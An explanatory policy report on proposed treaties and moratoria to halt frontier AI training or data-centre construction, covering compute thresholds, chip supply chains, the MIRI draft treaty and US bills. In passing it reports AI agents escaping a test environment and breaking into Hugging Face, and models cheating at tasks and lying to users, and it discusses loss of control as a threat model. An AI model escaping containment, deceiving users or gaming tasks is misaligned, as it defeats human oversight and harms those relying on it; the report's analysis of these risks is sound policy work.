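# Treaties to halt frontier AI development or data-centre construction: the proposals, their enforcement, and the problem of acting alone

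## Why chips and data centres are where a halt would be applied

A treaty to halt frontier AI development would commit governments not to train more powerful AI models, or not to build the data centres used to train them. Such treaties have been proposed, but none exists yet. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Most of the proposals come from worry that frontier models might be followed by artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody yet knows how to keep ASI under control.

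Supporters of a halt disagree about how to achieve it. Some want a worldwide halt now, some want the United States to stop building data centres at home first, and others want to prepare the means of slowing down but use them only when rivals do the same. Opponents reject any treaty because they doubt that states would keep it or think it would do more harm than good. Nearly every version of the argument focuses on computing hardware, the part of AI development that a government can most easily see and stop.

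### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. To train the model, a program feeds it text or problems, measures how far off its output is, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, which happens whenever a user asks it something. Both training and inference consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic. A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. "Compute" means the amount of calculation, and also the chips that supply it.

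The largest training run with a public estimate was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose figures much of this debate relies on, estimates that the run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers seldom publish this number, so newer models may well have used more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in the institute's records was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

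AI chips are processors that carry out many of these operations at once. Several companies make them in many versions, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024) with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses chips' published specifications, so real performance can differ. An H100 performs at most roughly 2×10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a single chip would need about 8,000 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, so companies wire them together by the hundred thousand.

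### An AI data centre in chips, megawatts and money

Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that hold AI chips under a common owner or operator. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone; cooling and other overheads add 20–50%. The table lists the five sites with the most IT power in late November 2026 and, for comparison, a Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

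| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

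At peak speed, Colossus 2 could in theory repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two days. Real runs reach well under half of that speed, so one to two weeks is a better guess.

The Colossus 2 data centre was built quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to February 2025. The site had 278,000 H100-equivalents by October 2025 and 1.1 million by June 2026, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion, or roughly $32,000 per H100-equivalent. A one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) site more usually takes two years to build. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site now under construction, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

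The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 with cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. That figure is already well out of date, since total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a single year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

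### Why compute and not data, ideas or people

Training also needs data, algorithms and skilled researchers, and a government could in principle restrict any of them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained that compute is easier to restrict because it can be detected, withheld and counted, and because its supply chain is very concentrated.

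Outsiders can detect large data centres. Epoch AI has no inspectors or access to state secrets, so it relies on satellite images, building permits and company statements. When it doesn't know how many chips a site has, it can infer the site's power from the cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI says these power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. However, its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and sites under 100 MW are much harder to spot.

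Chips are excludable, meaning that a state can keep someone from having them. They are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to ship them and a customs officer can seize them. A published algorithm, by contrast, cannot be withdrawn, and a dataset or a finished model can cross a border on a memory stick. Researchers can change employers or emigrate.

Compute can be counted because chips have published speeds, while nobody has a comparable measure for the quality of an idea. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the maximum size of any training run they could have carried out.

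These properties matter most at large scale. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that verification (checking that other parties are keeping an agreement) is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier work needs thousands of them. They accept that better algorithms also drive progress, so a limit on compute controls only one of the two.

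### The supply chain

The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Dutch export controls bar ASML from selling these machines to China, and American controls bar the sale of the best AI chips to Chinese buyers.

One customer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the AI processors produced on these machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the two generations of manufacturing process used to make the leading AI chips, called 5 and 3 nanometres. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply in quantity. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. It also has almost complete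 control of this step, called CoWoS packaging.

Packaging and memory are the tightest bottlenecks in AI chip production. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. The rest of that processor production went into phones, laptops and other products. A government that wanted to stop AI chip production could therefore target the packaging and memory lines and leave most of the advanced processor factories alone.

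Chip designers own few or no factories. Nvidia shipped about 65% of AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, Google shipped about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped the rest, according to a chart in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that five buyers at the end of the supply chain, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent much of it to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding Huawei, a dozen companies in four countries account for most of the chain.

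### Who leads, and by how much

The leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, as are xAI and Meta, which also operate at the largest scale. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests into one score, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

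Estimates of the lag in 2026 vary with the test. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In October Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports a shorter lag, measured from when a publicly available American model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

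These are different tests of different models, so they do not establish that the gap is closing. Three to eight months is a reasonable range for released models, but the gap between the companies' unreleased models could be larger. The next developer outside the two countries is further behind, perhaps by a couple of years according to Scher and colleagues.

China is much further behind in hardware than in models. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a ratio that Epoch AI expects to fall to 11 by 2028. It expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Together, these ratios imply that Huawei's output of computing power is about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and will be about one percent in 2028. Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind, so chip counts should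 not be treated as a direct measure of capability. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, and good methods spread quickly.

### What a rule can restrict

A proposed "halt" can mean different things, depending on whether it applies to a site, a stock of chips, a training run or research.

The simplest rule is one about sites, usually a moratorium (a temporary legal ban) on building data centres. Local authorities already issue the permits, and a construction site is hard to hide. But existing data centres would go on training models, and their owners could replace old chips with faster ones unless the rule also forbade that.

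Rules about chips apply to hardware already in use. A state can require owners to register their chips, cap the number that anyone may hold, or block exports. Because the same chips are used for both training and inference, a register shows how large a training run an owner could carry out, but not whether one is under way.

A limit on training runs restricts training itself and lets people keep using existing models. It needs a compute threshold, a level of training FLOP above which a developer must report a run, accept monitoring or not start. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Enforcing a threshold requires knowing what the chips inside a building are computing, which satellites cannot show.

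Restrictions on research are meant to stop algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Without them, a fixed compute threshold would permit more capable models every year. Research is also the hardest of the four to police because much of it leaves no physical trace, and the same draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

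### From the 2023 letter to autumn 2026

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. No leading laboratory paused. That May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI that set no limits on its development.

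Calls for binding limits returned in 2025. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in October the Future of Life Institute released a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, released their draft treaty in November. In December US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres.

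In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Connor Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours.

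## The case for an international halt now

Amodei and the executives who agreed with him want AI to advance more slowly, while others want it to stop. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The reasoning is that nobody can say in advance how large or capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, and that losing control of a superintelligence might kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Developers everywhere would therefore have to stop while they are still clearly short of that point.

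### Why stop before the danger is visible

Nobody can tell from a trained model's numerical weights how it will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on course to solve alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) before someone builds ASI. They point out that companies have failed at easier versions of the problem. In 2025, users could still get models to produce content that developers had tried to block, and models still cheated at tasks and lied to their users. The group would prefer to ban models based on their abilities rather than the compute used to train them, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

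Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, applied the same reasoning to governments in *The Closing Window* (2026). He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, including the spread of chips to untracked owners, better training methods, and war between the United States and China. He rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody knows at what point any of these developments becomes dangerous. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to measure whether a model could carry AI research forward on its own. Governments may therefore find out that they have passed such a point only afterwards.

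Barnett's most concrete argument is that a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The weights, the numbers that make up a model, take up only about one terabyte for the largest open-weight models, and normal training scatters copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors therefore have to watch every small cluster that could run it, as well as the large sites that could train one. This is a strong argument for halting too early rather than too late. It assumes only that some future model will be too dangerous for everyone to have, and does not depend on how likely extinction is.

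The halt also has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their main legal model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 members and usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues regard a single such failure with ASI as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so an ASI treaty would have to do better than the NPT.

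Supporters of a halt do not need to show that disaster is likely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is far too high, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a reactor safety rule rarely requires the world to give up a whole line of technology, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

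Some researchers would prefer a short pause, or none, and want AI systems to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that systems good enough to help might already be hard to control, while weaker ones might not solve the problem in time. They allow that the plan could work but argue that nobody should be confident in it. They are also sceptical of relying on better defences, because attackers could use AI before defenders had secured everything, and for some threats, perhaps biological weapons, attack may stay cheaper than defence.

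These arguments support stopping before the danger point, but they do not establish that the time to stop is now. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which examines the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book separately, makes a similar criticism. It finds that the book argues much less fully for a treaty as the best remedy, or for adopting one immediately, than for its other claims. Yudkowsky and Soares give their reason for urgency in a note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their website If Anyone Builds It. They advise states against taking smaller steps first because they think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late.

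An earlier proposal offers a little evidence on how early is too early for a halt. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Companies have since trained models with up to 500 times that much compute, possibly more, and nobody has lost control of a superintelligence. So a ban in 2023 would have come sooner than necessary, and the world would have gone without every frontier model since. We still don't know where the danger line is, and the next models could cross it. Barnett himself asks governments only for preparations, such as tracking chips, and says these do not amount to a halt. AI's unpredictability is a good reason to prepare early, but whether it is a reason to stop this year rather than in three years depends on how close one thinks dangerous systems are.

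### The MIRI draft, article by article

Scher and colleagues released their draft in November 2025 and published a conference version in July 2026. The draft has 15 articles, with arms-control precedents for each. The authors describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

Under Article I, members promise not to develop ASI or permit work that moves materially towards it. Article II defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build ASI.

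Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to every decision. The Council can admit more members, but other states that join the treaty have no vote. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director-general, who can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the chips and China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the NPT. Taiwan has not joined the NPT, but it follows the treaty's principles and has international inspectors in its nuclear plants.

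Article IV has the limits on training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports the run beforehand, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expected models trained with that much compute to be safe with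 the training methods of August 2025. Better methods produce more capable models from the same compute, so the same limit leaves a smaller safety margin today.

Article V requires any group of existing chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one group if they share a location, have fast links between them, or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals, though MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger site and use it remotely.

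States get 120 days to find, register and gather all these clusters. The appendix sets a conflicting, slower timetable, which looks more realistic. Inspectors start with sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and need up to two years for the rest.

Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory until someone installs them in a declared site. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The article normally allows sales only to members, which gives states a reason to join. The Council can also cap yearly production so that no member can stockpile chips and then leave.

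Under Article VII, people can keep running existing models while inspectors check that the chips are not training new ones. If inspectors cannot tell, the owner must switch the chips off. This permission assumes that running existing models could not do much to advance ASI research, as Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025. Delay probably threatens this assumption more than any other in the draft. Barnett still considered existing systems safe enough to run a year later, but he also warned that AI companies are racing to automate AI research. If they succeed before a treaty takes effect, governments would have to restrict inference as well, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

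Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would let AI improve without more compute. They cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The Technical Body sorts this research into "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, and "banned". Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Each state sets up an agency to enforce the rules, and American and Chinese officials may interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is manageable because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

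Article X protects whistleblowers, and members must offer them asylum. It also allows challenge inspections, in which a state has 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site. Each country can face up to 20 a year. But the Council must agree to each one unanimously, and the country concerned must approve the inspectors. The Council's only two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but this veto is a large gap in a treaty meant for states that do not trust each other.

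Under Article XI, an accused state has five days to explain itself. Article XII lets members respond to ASI development by any member or non-member with measures ranging from sanctions to military attack as a last resort. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test new models and use the results to revise the thresholds.

Article XIV allows only the Council to amend the treaty and provides for a conference of all members every three years. The treaty has no end date, but it is meant to last only until the world can develop ASI safely. Under Article XV, a state can leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. These terms make leaving deliberately difficult because one state's departure could restart the race.

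### What 16 chips can do

The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. The draft counts an H100 as performing about 10^15 operations a second, which is its speed for 16-bit arithmetic. (Its peak for less precise 8-bit arithmetic is about twice that.) Chips spend part of any real run waiting for data. Assuming 40% use, 16 chips complete 6.4×10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^22 operations takes about 18 days. A run of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long.

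| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 17 seconds | 28 minutes |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore enter the monitored range in under three weeks but would need about five years to break the ban, and AI chips typically last only a few years. Scher and colleagues estimate about one week and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use. On either set of assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban within a month, so the limit has to be this low and inspectors would have to find more than just the giant sites.

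Everyone would know where a giant site like Colossus 2 is, but if the American government expelled the inspectors, the site could pass 10^24 FLOP in half an hour and repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days. This breakout time (how long a state that abandons the agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids) is short because the chips would survive. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing models, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement instead.

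### Adoption in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. They describe a route in stages, which they call hypothetical and not a recommendation. First, the United States and China jointly promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries also start to track chips and research at home. Next, they set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits and try out inspections of each other's chips only in the third stage, and the full treaty comes in the fourth. Two later stages cover the research needed to make ASI safe and, eventually, the development of ASI.

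MIRI staff point out that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. This has happened in other fields, and if it happened with AI, a finished draft treaty would be useful. But the staged route is in tension with the argument for urgency. If each of the first three stages took a year, companies would keep training larger models for those three years, and the draft's assumption that existing models are safe to run might no longer hold by the time the treaty was in place. Yudkowsky and Soares want no smaller steps first, which is more consistent with the urgency, but their plan needs governments to change their minds much faster.

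### Other halt treaties

The If Anyone Builds It text has the same training thresholds and 16-chip limit as the MIRI draft, and much of the same wording, although a note explains that the book called eight chips clearly safe. It differs mainly in giving control of the treaty to a new International Superintelligence Agency, under a council of 15 states made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by all members. Most decisions, including challenge inspections, need only a majority. So neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone, but both would have to accept that other states could outvote them on a matter of national security.

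The two texts also differ on approvals and research. Under the If Anyone Builds It text, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, while the MIRI draft requires a signature from each superpower. The If Anyone Builds It text restricts more research, including any improvement to the methods behind frontier models and all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI draft restricts work in either area only if it would bring ASI materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

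The 2023 treaty by Miotti and Wasil is shorter and leaves more to be settled later. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP and regulates it above 10^21, and it bans human-level AI regardless of the compute used. States would report large concentrations of chips, but the treaty doesn't limit how many anyone may hold. They would also promise to negotiate an enforcement agency after signing. Any state can join, and the treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force without restraining any frontier developer. Members would review the thresholds every year. Like the MIRI draft, it has no fixed end date, and the future agency could lift the ban on strong evidence of safety. A state could leave after six months' notice and keep its chips. *Taking control* (2023) proposed that the United States and Britain first cap training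 at home, and that the first country to do so then draft a treaty.

Later proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds of several. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the "Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues designed in 2025 as a combination of FLOP caps, chip registries and licences that the chips themselves enforce. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others (2025), and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, add a cap on processing speed.

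| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Monitored or regulated above (FLOP) | Limit on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 10^21 | None, but states report large concentrations |
| Pause Button | 10^25 | None given | No speed cap given |
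| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 operations a second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 operations a second |

Miotti's own limit thus rose a thousandfold in two years. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would forbid a repeat of almost any recent frontier run, while a ban above 10^27 would have allowed a run twice the size of Grok 4's. The speed caps make the higher limits stricter than they look. *A Narrow Path* sets a cap equal to about 10,000 H100s, which at 40% use would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher and would allow such a run in a little over nine months. Supporters call both kinds of plan a halt, but the lower limit would mean a return to roughly the models of 2024, while the higher ones would restrain development near today's frontier.

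### What campaigners ask for

The public campaigns ask for something simpler and mostly give no numbers. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify a threshold, members or inspectors. Tens of thousands of people had signed it by the end of 2025.

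The organisers published a poll of Americans alongside it, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the present unregulated development, and those 95% may not all want a ban. More relevantly, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

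ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada similarly asks the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. In Britain, a member of ControlAI's coalition proposed a legal definition based on what systems can do, without mentioning FLOP. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* quotes the definition as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

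PauseAI, a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, goes further and wants a global pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Meindertsma also co-wrote the Pause Button plan, which comes closest to putting a number on PauseAI's demand. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is milder than any of these. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of unacceptable risks, with enforcement, but not to stop frontier development.

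Someone could support a ban on superintelligence by signing the Superintelligence Statement and still think that a limit of 10^24 FLOP on training runs is far too low. Supporters of a halt argue that nobody can recognise the danger point in advance. If they are right, inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence alone would have nothing to measure until it was too late. They would need a limit on compute, chips or tested abilities, and the limits in the detailed proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

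Legislators have so far taken up the simpler version. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A permanent ban is stricter than anything in the MIRI draft, whose authors want to build ASI eventually, but an American law would not bind China.

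In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's softer call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, though the group had spent 16 months collecting the signatures (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*).

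## The case for stopping data-centre construction at home first

Some Americans think a country, state or county should stop approving new AI data centres now, without waiting for others to agree, even though a US law cannot bind China. Hundreds of American towns and counties have already done so, mostly because of concerns about electricity, water and noise rather than superintelligence.

### What each motive requires

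After Denver's mayor announced a moratorium in February 2026, Senator Sanders gave the main reasons for one in a statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). He agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs. He added that AI would probably eliminate tens of millions of jobs and might become smarter than humans and escape their control. A domestic moratorium can solve some of these problems by itself, but not all.

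The case for acting alone is easiest to make for water use, noise and local air pollution. A county that refuses a data centre avoids the noise, the demand on its water supply and the pollution from the site's generators, even if the company then builds in another state or country.

Electricity is a little harder. A large data centre adds to demand, which can raise the price of power, and other customers may have to share the cost of new power lines. Grids cross county and state borders, so a county can refuse a site and still pay for one next door. A state or country can protect its customers better, without needing any foreign government to agree. It may not need a moratorium either. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make states consider charging data centres the full cost of the electricity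 infrastructure they need.

Greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever they are emitted, so stopping construction at home helps the climate only if the data centre is not built elsewhere instead, perhaps on a dirtier grid. Stopping construction at home does not by itself protect jobs, because an employer in Ohio can replace staff with a model that runs in Norway. To protect those jobs, a government would have to slow AI everywhere or regulate how employers at home use it.

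Foreign cooperation matters most when the motive is safety, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would be just as dangerous if another country built it. Stopping at home could still delay one by the six months or so that Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. The delay might be a little longer, because Chinese developers learn from American methods and would have less to copy. But unless other countries joined in, it would last months rather than years.

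### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a national version in March 2026. This bill is separate from the one Sanders wrote to ban superintelligence.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) counts a site as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it has a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or racks that can each draw at least 20 kilowatts, as modern AI sites do. Neighbouring or connected buildings with the same owner or operator count as one site, so a company could not avoid the limit by splitting a large site into small ones.

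At the density of Colossus 2, 20 MW can power about 18,000 H100-equivalents and their cooling. Assuming 40% use, they would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two days but would need more than two years to repeat Grok 4's training run. The bill would therefore cover every site that matters for frontier training, as well as many others.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade an existing one. Work on half-finished sites such as Fairwater Wisconsin would stop. The ban on upgrades should also keep faster chips out of old buildings. But the bill doesn't define an upgrade, so officials or courts would have to decide whether replacing a broken chip with a newer model counts.

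Existing sites could keep training and running models with no limit on FLOP. In three months, Colossus 2 alone could complete a training run about nine times the size of Grok 4's. The bill would slow the growth of American computing power, but developers could still train more capable models for some time.

The moratorium has no end date. It lasts until Congress passes one or more laws that meet three sets of conditions and expressly end it:

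- The federal government must review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers must share in the economic gains from AI, and policies must be in place to prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres must not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities affected must be able to reject them.

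These are demanding conditions, and it is hard to see how any law could ensure some of them, such as preventing all job displacement. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary law without meeting any of them. The safety condition applies to products before their release, so a company could apparently still train a dangerous system and use it internally.

The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, and could send inspectors and issue subpoenas. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the size of training runs, which a treaty inspector would need. Most of the bill's detail addresses local and economic concerns, though its findings begin with warnings of catastrophe.

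The last part of the bill would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. A *Section by Section* summary (2026) describes this as a ban on American-origin advanced chips, but the bill's text also covers networking equipment and data storage. The ban would apply to allies as well as rivals. The United States itself would not have such laws when the ban took effect. Probably no other country has them today, so at first the ban would cover almost the whole world.

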